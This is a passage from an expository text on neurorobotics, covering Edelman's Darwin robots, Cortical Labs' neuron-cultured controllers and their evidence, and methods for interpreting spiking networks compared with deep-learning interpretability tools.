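Here c is the strength of a connection, s_j is the activity of the sending unit, s_i is the activity of the receiving unit and η is a learning rate. B is positive when the receiving unit is very active, which strengthens the connection if the sending unit is active too, and negative when the receiving unit is only slightly active, which weakens it. The last term pulls an unused connection back towards its starting strength, c₀. V is the value signal, which multiplies everything.

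V is never negative, and a bad taste raises it just as a good taste does. It therefore controls how fast the robot learns, while the motor area that the taste has just activated determines whether the robot learns to approach or to avoid. When the robot tastes a blob-covered block, for example, the avoidance area is active, so the connections to that area from the units that respond to blobs grow stronger. In the three-factor rule, by contrast, a punishment reverses the change. Darwin VII's built-in preferences therefore depend on the fixed wiring from its taste sensors as well as on its value system.

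The builders fixed what tasted good, but training could also change what activated the value system and so drove learning. Connections from the visual and auditory areas to the system's four units were adjustable, so after training, the sight of a block could activate it before the robot tasted anything. The robot could then learn about a new cue that predicted a familiar one, which psychologists call second-order conditioning.

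The team trained seven Darwin VII "subjects", which shared the same body and general anatomy but had different random starting connections. After 10 encounters with good blocks and 10 with bad ones, the subjects responded correctly more than 90% of the time. In other experiments, the team swapped the tastes after training to study how the robot learned the reverse.

Edelman describes such devices as learning to categorise "without a priori instruction". This is true in that nobody told the robot which pattern went with which taste. But its builders made the patterns much easier for it to see by giving it visual units for blobs, horizontal lines and vertical lines, which were exactly the patterns on the blocks. Its simulated ears also covered only 2.9 to 4.2 kHz.

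### The same behaviour from different wiring

The seven subjects came to categorise the blocks in similar ways, but Krichmar (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, reports that each had "highly individual patterns of changes in synaptic strengths". Even the pattern of activity that a striped block produced in the inferotemporal area depended on each robot's past encounters with stripes.

Edelman's theory predicts this, since selection can produce the same behaviour by strengthening different circuits. These differences make the robots harder to inspect. A unit that responds to stripes in one robot may do something else in the next, so a chart of the first robot's network won't explain the second. Two robots that respond the same way to stripes and blobs might also respond differently to a pattern new to both, and the original test would not reveal this.

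Deep-learning networks that start from different random weights also end up with different weights, so brain-like anatomy doesn't cause the variation. The practical difference is in how people use the networks. A company can train one deep-learning controller, test it and install identical copies in a thousand robots. If a thousand Darwin VIIs each learned from their own experience, testing one would reveal less about the other 999.

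### Darwin X and the hidden platform

Darwin VII could associate a sight with a taste, but it had no memory for sequences of events. Edelman's team built Darwin X to study that kind of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in people and rats. Its simulated brain had 50 areas and about 1.5 million connections, roughly three times as many as Darwin VII's.

The test was a dry version of the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims around a tank of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. Darwin X searched a 16-by-14-foot black enclosure for a circle of black paper on the floor. Its camera could not detect the circle, but an infrared sensor could at close range. Strips of coloured paper on the walls served as landmarks. As the robot explored, some units in its simulated hippocampus became place cells, each active only when the robot was in a particular part of the enclosure.

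Darwin X's value system distinguished good outcomes from bad. Reaching the platform strengthened recently active connections, and hitting a wall weakened them. The size of the change depended on how far the outcome differed from the value system's prediction, which was represented by its activity. If the activity had risen to 0.9 as the robot neared the platform, and arriving was worth 1, the learning signal would be only 0.1. If the robot came across the platform unexpectedly, with the activity at 0, the signal would be 1. Between such events, any rise in the prediction also strengthened connections, so places on the way to the platform gradually gained value too.

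To choose a direction, the robot stopped, looked straight ahead and 60 degrees to each side, and compared the activity of its motor area at each heading. It then chose a heading at random, with the odds strongly favouring the one with the most activity. If the activities were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, it would take the first heading about 79% of the time.

Nine subjects each had 16 trials. The median time to find the platform fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 in the last four. That is still slow for a room less than five metres across, partly because the robot spent nine seconds looking around before each choice. When the team removed the platform, a trained Darwin X searched mostly where the platform had been, as a trained rat does.

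Darwin X's subjects differed in behaviour as well as in wiring. Krichmar and Hwu (2022) report in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* that some went directly to the platform, others found it by bouncing off the red or blue wall, and some learned better than others. When the same robot passed through the same spot on the same heading in two trials, the same place cell fired, but a different set of neurons caused it to fire. Biologists call this degeneracy, and it helps a brain keep working after damage. It also means that an explanation of why a cell fired in one trial may not hold in another.

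### Football and mountain trails

Edelman hoped that engineers would combine brain-based devices with ordinary programming. His institute built a football-playing robot on a Segway, with a simulated brain for learning and conventional programs for some of its reflexes. In 2005 it won all five of its games against a Segway robot from Carnegie Mellon University that used standard AI. Edelman credits this largely to what the robot had learned before the games. But Krichmar and Hwu mention another advantage, a hoop of plastic tubing that the team fastened around the robot's body after much trial and error. The robot was too slow to catch a moving ball, and the hoop trapped any ball passed to it. The wins are good evidence for hybrid machines, but they can't show how much the simulated brain contributed.

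Jeffrey Krichmar, who worked on both Darwin VII and Darwin X, later ran a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. One of its robots drove itself along a mountain trail in Colorado using TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip from IBM, with a hobby battery powering both the robot and the chip. The robot's controller was a deep-learning image network the team had trained on graphics processors. Krichmar had long argued that anatomy is the most important feature of a brain, and he admits in *Neurorobotics* that this robot did not follow that principle. It was a neurorobot only in its hardware, with no value system or simulated brain regions.

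Krichmar and Hwu still recommend value systems, and they also suggest building in trade-offs. A robot might have to balance exploring against using what it already knows, or seeking company against keeping to itself. Simulated versions of the brain's chemical signals would shift the balance. This makes behaviour more lifelike, which is useful for studying animals, but it could also make the robot harder to predict, because the robot might respond differently to the same sights and sounds depending on its internal state.

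### The Neurorobotics Platform

Building a Darwin took a specialised team, and few laboratories could do it. The Human Brain Project, a European Union programme, tried to make this kind of research easier with the Neurorobotics Platform, software for connecting a simulated brain to a simulated robot. Falotico, Vannucci and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework*. A researcher could choose a body, an environment and a brain model, link the model's output to the robot's muscles or motors, and run the experiment online or on a supercomputer.

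The platform's most ambitious use was RoboBrain, a joint project with two Japanese institutes to put a large spiking model of a rodent's brain in control of a simulated rodent body. By February 2021 a whole-brain model was running on a Swiss supercomputer and driving simulated muscles. The eventual aim was to reproduce a particular animal experiment entirely in software. In a more practical use, researchers from the German institute Fortiss trained a network on the platform to insert a peg into a hole, then moved the network to Intel's Loihi chip, where it guided a real robot arm.

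The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after ten years, with some 500 scientists and about €600 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Work on its Neurorobotics Platform (NRP), the largest public attempt to give researchers a shared platform for building neurorobots, seems to have stopped at about the same time. Version 4.0, from 28 February 2023, is still the newest item on the platform's news page, *NRP latest headlines*, and the Human Brain Project's documentation for the slightly later version 4.1.1 also dates from 2023. A successor programme, EBRAINS 2.0, keeps the project's tools and data available. Its plans mention neurorobotics as a technology that might benefit, but the work it reports on CORDIS, the EU's research database, is mainly about brain atlases, medical models and "digital twins" of brains.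 Researchers can still build neurorobots with other simulators.

### Hippocampal navigation in 2026

Researchers are still working on robot navigation based on the hippocampus. Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation*, gave a simulated wheeled robot three sets of place cells: 2,000 that each covered a small area, 500 that each covered a medium-sized area, and 250 that each covered a large one. Place cells in real hippocampuses cover a similar range of area sizes.

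The first time the robot reaches its goal, the model replays the route backwards and strengthens the connection from each place cell along it to a "reward cell", with the largest increases for cells near the goal. After that, the model predicts which place cells would be active if the robot moved in each of eight directions, and scores each direction by how strongly those cells would activate the reward cell. It gives the most weight to whichever set of place cells shows the clearest differences between directions.

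With a barrier in a 20-by-20-metre arena, the robot needed 686 steps on average with all three sets, compared with more than 2,200 with only the small or only the large areas. But in an open arena, the medium-sized areas alone did slightly better than all three sets together (480 steps compared with 532). Dukenbaev and colleagues compared the model only with single-set versions of itself, so the results don't show how it would do against a standard mapping program or a deep-learning controller.

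The model also has a fixed safety rule. If a direction would take the robot too close to an obstacle, that direction's score becomes zero, whatever the robot has learned. This is a sensible way to limit a learning system, but the rule doesn't apply to the robot's final heading, which is an average of all the directions, weighted by their scores. If there is an obstacle straight ahead and the directions 45 degrees to either side score equally well, the average points straight at the obstacle.

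### Testing theories of the brain

Most of these programs did not aim to produce a generally capable robot. Edelman's devices were experiments on how brains work. Simple tasks suit that purpose because researchers can compare the robot's behaviour directly with a rat's.

The robots' results provide little evidence of general competence, because they were tested on narrow tasks. Darwin VII had to tell two kinds of block apart, and Darwin X had to find one platform. Dukenbaev and colleagues modelled one of their 2026 experiments on the same water maze, with one fixed goal and no physical robot. Krichmar is optimistic about the field but concedes that researchers too often "focus on a particular brain area or behavior", and wants future neurorobots to show that they can generalise across several kinds of task and over longer periods.

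Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that navigation could lead to broader abilities, since brains seem to reuse their navigation circuits for other purposes. When rats had to hold down a lever until a rising tone reached a certain pitch, cells in the hippocampus responded to particular pitches much as place cells respond to places. When people compare others by competence and popularity, activity in a neighbouring region follows a similar pattern. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that robots should likewise learn about the world by acting in it before they learn language, whereas many vision-language-action models start from a network trained on text.

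The evidence for this comes from animals and people. If a robot used its map of a room to reason about something other than the room, that would give us much stronger reason to expect general competence from this approach than if another robot found a hidden platform.

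## Robots controlled by living neurons

Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, works with real human neurons rather than simulated ones, and in October 2026 it used some of them to steer a robot dog. Engineers did not write the rule by which these neurons learn, and nobody fully understands it.

### The loop around the neurons

The company sells a machine, the CL1, that keeps neurons alive and connects them to a computer. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, co-founder Brett Kagan explains that technicians take a little blood or skin, turn some of the cells into stem cells and grow neurons from those. One CL1 can keep about 800,000 neurons alive for up to six months, and whatever they have learned is lost when they die. The neurons grow on an array of electrodes that deliver small pulses of current and detect the spikes of nearby cells. The Independent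 put the price at around $35,000, and researchers can also use the company's own machines over the internet.

To control anything, the neurons need ordinary software on both sides of them. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a study by Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, write the whole arrangement as:

output = decode(biology(encode(input)))

Their test case was a virtual creature looking for food in a walled grid of 6 by 6 squares. It has one sensor, which reads −1 if the smell of food is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest ahead, and 1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The encoding step turns this reading, x, into a pulse rate:

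F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x + 1) / 2

If F_min is 4 pulses a second and F_max is 40, the neurons receive 4 when the food is to the left, 22 when it is ahead and 40 when it is to the right or behind. All the electrodes in the input region deliver the same pulses at the same time, so only the rate carries information.

The pulses make nearby neurons fire, and the activity spreads through the culture. Software counts the spikes in three other regions, which stand for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The creature makes the move whose region is most active compared with its usual activity before the episode.

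The neurons then receive feedback. If the creature has found food or moved to where the smell is stronger, the electrodes deliver five regular bursts at 100 pulses a second. Otherwise they deliver random pulses. This method comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that neural systems try to make their surroundings predictable. If that is right, a culture should change its behaviour until it receives fewer random pulses.

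Encoding and decoding stay fixed during a trial, but the middle term of the formula does not. Zhou and colleagues describe the culture's state, θ, like this:

θ(t) = g(i(t−1), θ(t−1))

Here g is the unknown biological process that changes the culture, and i can be the culture's last response, the feedback, or nothing. It can be nothing because living neurons fire spontaneously and their connections change even when no signal arrives. Unlike a frozen deep-learning network, which changes only when somebody changes it, the culture can therefore respond differently to the same pulses an hour later, even if nobody has trained it in the meantime.

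### Pong and Doom

Cortical Labs first attracted wide attention in 2022 with its DishBrain experiment, in which about 800,000 human and mouse neurons played the video game Pong, according to New Atlas. The location of the stimulation signaled the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. Kagan (2023) reported in *Brain cells in an in vitro dish as an information processing device* that the cultures hit the ball significantly more often than controls did. Cortical Labs' engineers chose the feedback that rewarded hits over misses, although the company writes that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong".

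In February 2026 the company posted a video of 200,000 neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game set in three-dimensional corridors. The neurons played clumsily, and their character died often. Their contribution is much harder to judge here because the software around them was learning too. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train the encoder, a network that turns the game's screen into patterns of stimulation. A decoder with adjustable weights turned the neurons' spikes into moves.

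Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, suspects that the conventional software may have learned to play the game without relying on the neurons, and quotes Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts choosing the actions itself. But Cole made that remark in *doom-neuron* about an optional, more complicated decoder. The decoder in the video only took a weighted sum of the spikes.

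Cole's main evidence is that learning stopped completely when random numbers or zeros replaced the spikes. This shows that the system needed the neurons to pass on information, but not that the neurons learned. Information about the game could reach the decoder only through them, so replacing their spikes would have stopped any learning even if the neurons never changed. Cole also froze the encoder and still saw the rewards improve. That is better evidence, but the decoder's weights can change under the default settings, so the improvement might have come from the decoder.

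### 1,296 ways to stimulate a culture

The navigation study avoids this problem by keeping all the software unchanged during each trial, so only the cells can adapt. Its main difficulty was finding stimulation that the cells could learn from. Zhou and colleagues varied six settings: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of each pulse, and two settings that control the pace of the game. This gave 1,296 combinations, which they tested on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours.

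In the first stage, the team tested the combinations in trials of 30 moves on 16 cultures containing a mixture of cortical and hippocampal neurons. They shortlisted 64 combinations and ran each four times on ten new cultures, which contained only cortical neurons. Five cultures played 150 moves without a break. The other five played five episodes of 30 moves, with two minutes' rest between episodes. The team kept 12 combinations that consistently beat the controls.

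The main measure was the reward a culture earned as a share of the maximum possible. The best cultures earned 3.6 times as much as a recording of spontaneous neural activity in the unbroken test, and 5.6 times as much in the test with rests. In the same two tests, they earned 1.18 and 1.25 times as much as a deep Q-network, a small neural network that learns a score for each action by trial and error.

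Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the creature made the correct move for its sensor reading during the five-episode test, where guessing would give a rate of 0.33.

| Condition | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Best 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Worst 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
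| Best 1%, with the three output regions reassigned | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Fluid without cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The electronics alone could not do the task, since the fluid without cells scored far below chance. Reassigning the output regions also removed the improvement on average. But when the team swapped only left and right, the score still rose from 0.33 to 0.41, because the cultures had mostly learned when to go forward and much less about which way to turn.

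The reward may be part of the problem. As published, it depends on changes in the strength of the smell, which depends only on the distance to the food. Turning on the spot doesn't change that distance, so even a correct turn would seem to bring random pulses, just as a mistake does.

### How strong the evidence is

With so many combinations tested, some will probably look good by luck. Even if none of the 1,296 had any effect, 13 would still be in the best 1%. The second stage is a reasonable check, because a combination that was merely lucky on the first cultures would usually do worse on new ones. Zhou and colleagues also report that learning reappeared when they applied the best settings to different cultures in other sessions, though they leave open how widely this holds.

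The 12 winners also share the same pulse strength, number of stimulation periods per move and minimum pulse rate, and they include every combination of three maximum pulse rates, two pulse widths and two speeds. If they had won by chance, their settings would probably have been more scattered.

Luck may still have exaggerated the size of the effect, because the published scores come from the best performers in the second stage. The best 1% reached 0.53, but the best 10% reached only 0.42. All of the improvement in the best 1% came in the last episode, and a sixth episode would have helped show whether it lasted.

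The comparison with the deep Q-network needs more care. The team tried about 9,500 settings for the network, but 150 moves is very little experience for this kind of learner. It starts with random weights, spends many early moves exploring, and changes its weights only slightly after each result so that one lucky move doesn't affect it too much. Deep Q-networks normally make up for this by storing their experiences and learning from each one many times. Here the network could use each experience only once, to match the conditions for the neurons.

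With up to 1,000 episodes instead of five, the network earned about 75% of the maximum reward. It needed at least four times as many episodes as the cultures to match their five-episode score. The cultures therefore learned from fewer moves than this particular network did, but they might not stay ahead after longer training. Their scores had not levelled off, so nobody knows how well they could eventually do.

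The cultures may also have benefited from earlier trials, which a new deep Q-network has not had. Each culture went through many trials with only two minutes' rest between them, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that effects could have carried over from one trial to the next.

A simpler program would have been harder for the neuron cultures to beat. The pole-balancing chip described earlier learned a table of 144 scores, but a table for this task would need only nine, one for each pairing of a sensor reading and a move. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods because they wanted to compare the cultures with methods that have more complex learning dynamics. But living neurons would have to learn faster than a program using the nine-score table to count as unusually quick learners.

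The study doesn't show an energy saving either. A typical CL1 drew 22.7 watts, mostly to keep the cells alive and connected. Zhou and colleagues compare this with roughly 600 watts for a workstation with a graphics processor, but a network with eight hidden units doesn't need a workstation. With the best settings, each move and its feedback took between 6 and 12 seconds, so even the faster cultures used about 136 joules per move. That is about ten thousand times what the Loihi 2 chip used per decision when steering the simulated Astrobee.

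### The robot dog

The robot dog applies the same approach to a physical machine. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that the neurons direct the dog towards a target on a simple map and that feedback signals guide their learning. According to *Des scientifiques ont connecté des neurones humains à un chien robot* (Coirault, 2026), the cells sit in a box a few metres from the dog and signal which direction it should take.

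Kagan argues that robots have become very good at walking and even acrobatics, but still struggle to decide "where and when to do actions". The dog reflects this view, since its neurons choose a direction while conventional software presumably moves the legs. The demonstration is therefore less impressive than a phrase like "powered by human brain cells" suggests, because keeping a four-legged machine upright requires much faster and more complicated control than choosing a direction.

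Kagan calls the dog "a simple demonstration", and Nield describes the technology as not yet particularly fast or efficient. Nield gives no success rate and doesn't mention a control experiment without cells, so for now the grid study is much better evidence that a culture of neurons can learn to navigate.

### Sixty electrodes and a drifting culture

Researchers have to rely on the electrodes to know what the neurons are doing. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* that the CL1 has 64 electrodes, of which 60 are usable. With 800,000 neurons, that is about 13,000 neurons per electrode. In the navigation study, the mixed cultures started with 200,000 neurons, or more than 3,000 per electrode. An electrode detects only the cells close to it, so most of the controller's activity goes unrecorded.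 Edelman's team, by contrast, could look up the activity of every unit in Darwin X.

The signals the electrodes record also change over time, which researchers call drift. Schottlender and colleagues, working from Dresden, used a CL1 culture in Melbourne to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, delivered each pixel through its own electrode and trained a decoder to recognise the culture's responses. They then stopped training the decoder and began giving the culture reward and punishment feedback. Their best session reached 95.6% accuracy, but the decoder had already reached 91.9% before any feedback, so the culture's learning can account for only a small part of the result.

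With the other encoding methods, accuracy fell once feedback began, in one case from 85.9% to 62.1%. Schottlender and colleagues think those kinds of stimulation suited the neurons less well. Alternatively, the feedback may have changed how the culture responded, making a decoder trained on its earlier responses less accurate.

Using electrodes affected by drift lowered the best accuracy from 87.6% to 83.3%, with the number of electrodes unchanged. In later experiments the culture's activity became concentrated in one small area, and accuracy fell even after the team tried to compensate. All these figures come from a single culture, and another might behave quite differently. The team also ran some methods far more often than others. The task was close to the limit of what this system could do. With four digits instead of two, accuracy dropped to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

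Drift can change a robot's behaviour without any software fault or new training. If a region of the culture that used to respond to food on the left gradually stops firing, the decoder will keep applying its old rule and send the robot the wrong way. Engineers can recalibrate the decoder, but they first have to notice that the culture has changed.

### Moral status

Living cultures also raise the question of whether the controller itself could be harmed. Kagan and colleagues claimed in the title of their 2022 paper on Pong that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience", and critics replied that such terms "ought to be used with more caution", according to Wikipedia's article *Cortical Labs*. The same article cites a 2023 paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, which found no "clear evidence for artificial suffering" in the experiment but concluded that the question would deserve serious attention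 as the technology grows. Kagan now warns against imagining that the cells enjoy a game, describing a culture as less complex than an insect and comparing the question of what it likes to asking whether a computer likes its reward function. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because human neurons are the only material we know can support suffering when organised as a brain. The number of cells does not settle the matter either, since a fruit fly's brain has only about 140,000 neurons. A better argument against moral status is that a flat culture has no pain receptors and nothing like the organisation of an animal's brain. That argument will weaken if laboratories succeed in growing larger and more structured cultures, as many are trying to do.

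## Whether people can read what these systems have learned

When a robot controlled by a culture of living neurons turns left, an engineer who wants to know why has only the signals from 60 electrodes. If the controller is a simulated network, the engineer can look up every value in it but may still not know why the robot turned. It therefore helps to divide interpretability into three questions: whether people can record every signal inside the controller, whether they can work out what a signal means, and whether they can show that the signal causes the behaviour it seems to explain.

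When a warehouse robot brakes for no visible reason, its engineers may find units that respond to shadows. But those units may have no effect on the brakes, since other parts of the network could be reacting to the same change in light. To test this, the engineers have to silence the units when a shadow appears and see whether the robot still brakes. They should also activate the units on a bright, even floor and see whether it brakes.

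*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about deep-learning networks on a similar scale with six levels. Detecting a property in a network's activity supports a claim near the bottom of the scale, while a claim near the top requires changing that activity and measuring the effect on behaviour.

### Controllers built from equations

Controllers that engineers derive from equations do well on all three questions. In an arm controller built with the Neural Engineering Framework, for example, engineers decide which quantity each population of neurons represents and can decode it from the spikes at any moment.

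In some designs even a single spike has a known meaning. Malcolm and Casco-Rodriguez (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks*, describe a network from 2020 that solves problems of this form:

minimise E(y) while keeping Fx − Gy ≤ T

Here x is the input, y is the network's answer, and E is the quantity to be minimized. Each row of the inequality sets one limit on y and corresponds to one neuron, whose membrane potential is that row of Fx − Gy and whose threshold is that row of T. Between spikes, y changes in the direction that reduces E. When y reaches a limit, the matching neuron fires, and the spike pushes y back.

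If y were a robot's speed and one limit were 2 metres per second, that limit's neuron would fire each time the speed reached 2. An engineer could also predict that if the neuron failed, the network would stop enforcing that limit. Malcolm and Casco-Rodriguez report that such networks tolerate the death of neurons well, because each neuron accounts for only one piece of the boundary, but the robot could still be unsafe if the missing piece were the speed limit.

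This network is readable because people wrote down the problem before building the network. A conventional program for the same problem would be just as readable, so the readability doesn't come from the spikes.

### Maps made from the gaps between spikes

When gradient descent sets the weights, nobody chooses what the neurons represent. Software can still save every potential and spike in a simulated network, but people have to work out what they mean afterwards. A hidden neuron may carry information in how often it fires or in how soon, and people don't know in advance which to check. Malcolm and Casco-Rodriguez note that neuroscientists still debate which of these codes real neurons use.

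Grad-CAM, a popular tool for conventional image networks, uses gradients to colour the parts of a picture that most affect the network's answer. Spiking networks have no usable gradient, so engineers substitute a surrogate during training. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, tried Grad-CAM with surrogate gradients and got blurred maps, because the approximation errors accumulated from layer to layer.

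They therefore designed a method that needs no gradients, the Spike Activation Map. It relies on a finding from biology that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. For each neuron that fires at time t, the method looks back at the neuron's earlier spikes and adds up a score:

N = sum of exp(−γ |t − t′|) over all earlier spike times t′

The constant γ sets how quickly spikes count for less as they age. If γ is 0.5, a neuron that is firing now and also fired one and two steps ago scores 0.61 + 0.37 = 0.98. If its earlier spikes were instead eight and nine steps ago, it scores 0.03. A neuron that isn't firing now scores zero. At each time step, adding the scores of all the neurons that respond to the same part of the picture gives the value for that part of a heat map.

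Kim and Panda tested this on an 11-layer network that sorted small photographs into 200 categories. The map highlighted a lion's eyes and nose in an early layer and the whole face in a later one. When they put two pictures side by side, the activity covered both at first, then settled on the one that matched the network's final classification.

Kim and Panda also compared two kinds of spiking network, those trained directly with surrogate gradients and those converted from conventional networks. Maps from the directly trained networks looked more like a conventional network's Grad-CAM map, and they concluded that these networks were more interpretable. This doesn't follow, because a converted network may really be responding to the wrong part of the picture, in which case a map that highlights that part is correct. The comparison also inflated the agreement by using, for each picture, whichever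 time step matched Grad-CAM best.

### Counting weights and silence

A Spike Activation Map shows where a network is active, but not which answer the activity supports. Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, added that information by bringing in the weights. Their method, Temporal Spike Attribution, works like this:

1. It scores each neuron's recent spikes with Kim and Panda's formula, using a decay that matches the neuron's own leak. In one version silence counts too, and every step without a spike subtracts a small amount.
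2. It multiplies each score by the weights of the neuron's outgoing connections, so a spike that travels through a negative weight counts against whatever lies beyond.
3. It carries these products forward through the layers and multiplies the result by the probability the network assigns to each answer.
4. It repeats the calculation for earlier moments. For every possible answer, this produces a map of which sensor counted for or against it, and when.

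Nguyen and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. One was artificial, with two on-off sensors and a different correct answer for each of the four combinations, so they knew what reasoning to expect. The other was to identify what a person was doing, using 35 days of data from sensors in two people's homes, such as those on a bed and a cupboard. In one case the network mistook breakfast for lunch, and the map showed that opening the cupboard had counted more towards lunch.

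To check the maps, the team deleted stretches of input, starting with those each map ranked as most important, and measured how well the network still performed. If a map is right, performance should drop quickly, so a lower score is better.

| Task and network | Spike Activation Map | Attribution, spikes only | Attribution, counting silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, shallowest | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
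| Artificial, deepest | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Home sensors, shallowest | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Home sensors, deepest | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Including silence made the biggest difference. This makes sense in the artificial task, where one answer is correct only when both sensors are off. In the deepest networks, including the weights but not silence helped little or made things worse.

The deletion test gives causal evidence that an input such as the cupboard mattered, but it doesn't show which neurons made it matter. Because the method multiplies many numbers smaller than 1, its scores also shrank almost to zero in deeper networks and tended to flip between positive and negative. The deepest home-sensor network had just two hidden layers, with 50 and 25 neurons, and all of the home-sensor networks had a balanced accuracy of only about 50%.

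### Whether the gap has closed

Nguyen and colleagues knew of only two major earlier works on explaining spiking networks, Kim and Panda's and a method for one type of network with no hidden layer. Their count was slightly low, because in *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks*, Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2022) had already mapped the parts of an input that make it unfamiliar to a network. But in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024) still found "only a handful of methods". They changed the training so that each layer learns to be very active when a picture comes with the right label and almost silent when it comes with a wrong one. This produces specialised neurons that are easier to trace.

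The methods of 2026 are more rigorous. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) can prove that their explanations hold. They restrict every weight to 0 or 1 (or to −1, 0 or 1) and remove the leak, so that a logical formula can describe exactly when each neuron fires. A program then starts with all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and tries removing them one at a time. It puts a pixel back only if the remaining pixels no longer guarantee the same output for all possible values of the removed ones. The explanation is the set of pixels left at the end, none of which can be removed without losing the guarantee.

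Kar and colleagues compared this with SHAP, a widely used method that estimates the importance of inputs without looking inside a network. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer, so they could not have affected the answer. That is worrying for anyone who relies on such tools to certify a robot.

These guaranteed explanations are slow to compute, however. For a network with 32 hidden neurons and only three digits to tell apart, the first version of the method took almost 11 hours per explanation, and a faster one took about eight minutes. The explanations are also long. For a network with 128 hidden neurons that recognised all ten digits, the average explanation listed 437 pixels, more than half the picture. Those pixels were sufficient to determine the network's answer, but a person would struggle to learn anything from the list. The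 method depends on simple weights more than on spikes, and other researchers had already produced similar explanations for binary networks that don't spike.

In *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) first examined integrated gradients in a spiking version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Integrated gradients is a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to the output. These contributions should add up to the total change in the output. If blacking out a whole picture lowers the score for "ship" by 10, the contributions of its parts should sum to 10. With surrogate gradients, the sum missed the total by a median of 24%. This casts some doubt on applied work such as *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization*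 (2025), which uses gradients to explain the decisions of a spiking fraud detector.

Their alternative intervenes inside the network. It first makes the units for every patch of the picture fire at random, at their usual average rate. Then it returns them to normal in stages, one patch at a time within each stage, and credits each change in the output to the patch it has just adjusted. These contributions add up exactly to the total change in the output. But the full method runs the network 13,328 times per picture, and maps made from two halves of the same samples correlated at only 0.63. The networks were small and classified about 64% of their test pictures correctly.

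The gap with deep learning has narrowed a good deal in methods since 2023, but hardly at all in what those methods have explained. All of these methods explain classifiers, which receive an input and give one answer. A robot's controller issues new commands many times a second, and each movement changes what its sensors detect next. A map of the inputs behind a single command would therefore do little to explain why the robot crossed the room. *Causal pieces* (2025), which offers a mathematical tool for analysing spiking networks, still calls their computational capabilities "poorly understood".

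### When the signals can't all be recorded

Everything so far assumes a complete record of the network's activity, which is easy to get in simulation but harder on a chip. Even on the digital Loihi 2, connecting a probe could change how the plug-insertion network behaved. On an analogue chip, engineers would need extra circuits to measure every membrane potential. They could instead study a simulation with the same weights, but no two analogue chips behave exactly alike, so an explanation drawn from the simulation might not hold for the chip inside the robot.

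Living cultures are much harder to read. Each electrode of a CL1 serves thousands of neurons, so most signals are not recorded, and drift can make a correct description of a region wrong a few hours later. Researchers can stimulate the cells around an electrode, but this is far less precise than switching off one chosen neuron in a simulation. They know only the last step for certain, because their own software converts a region's spikes into a left turn, and they can only guess why that region fired.

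### Deep learning's tools

People can record every signal in a deep-learning network too, but that has not been enough to explain its behaviour. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained in 2023 that "we understand the math of the trained network exactly", but not why the mathematics leads to the behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out, has had far more attention than the study of spiking networks, mostly because of language models.

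One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Two units can represent three features if each feature is a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. When only one feature is present, the readings along the other two directions are negative, and the network can ignore them. But each unit helps represent more than one feature, so its activity has no single meaning.

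Researchers try to recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, and f is a much longer list of features. The function σ typically turns negative values into zeros, and x̂ is an approximation of x rebuilt from the features. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to bring x̂ close to x while keeping most of f at zero. A person can then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

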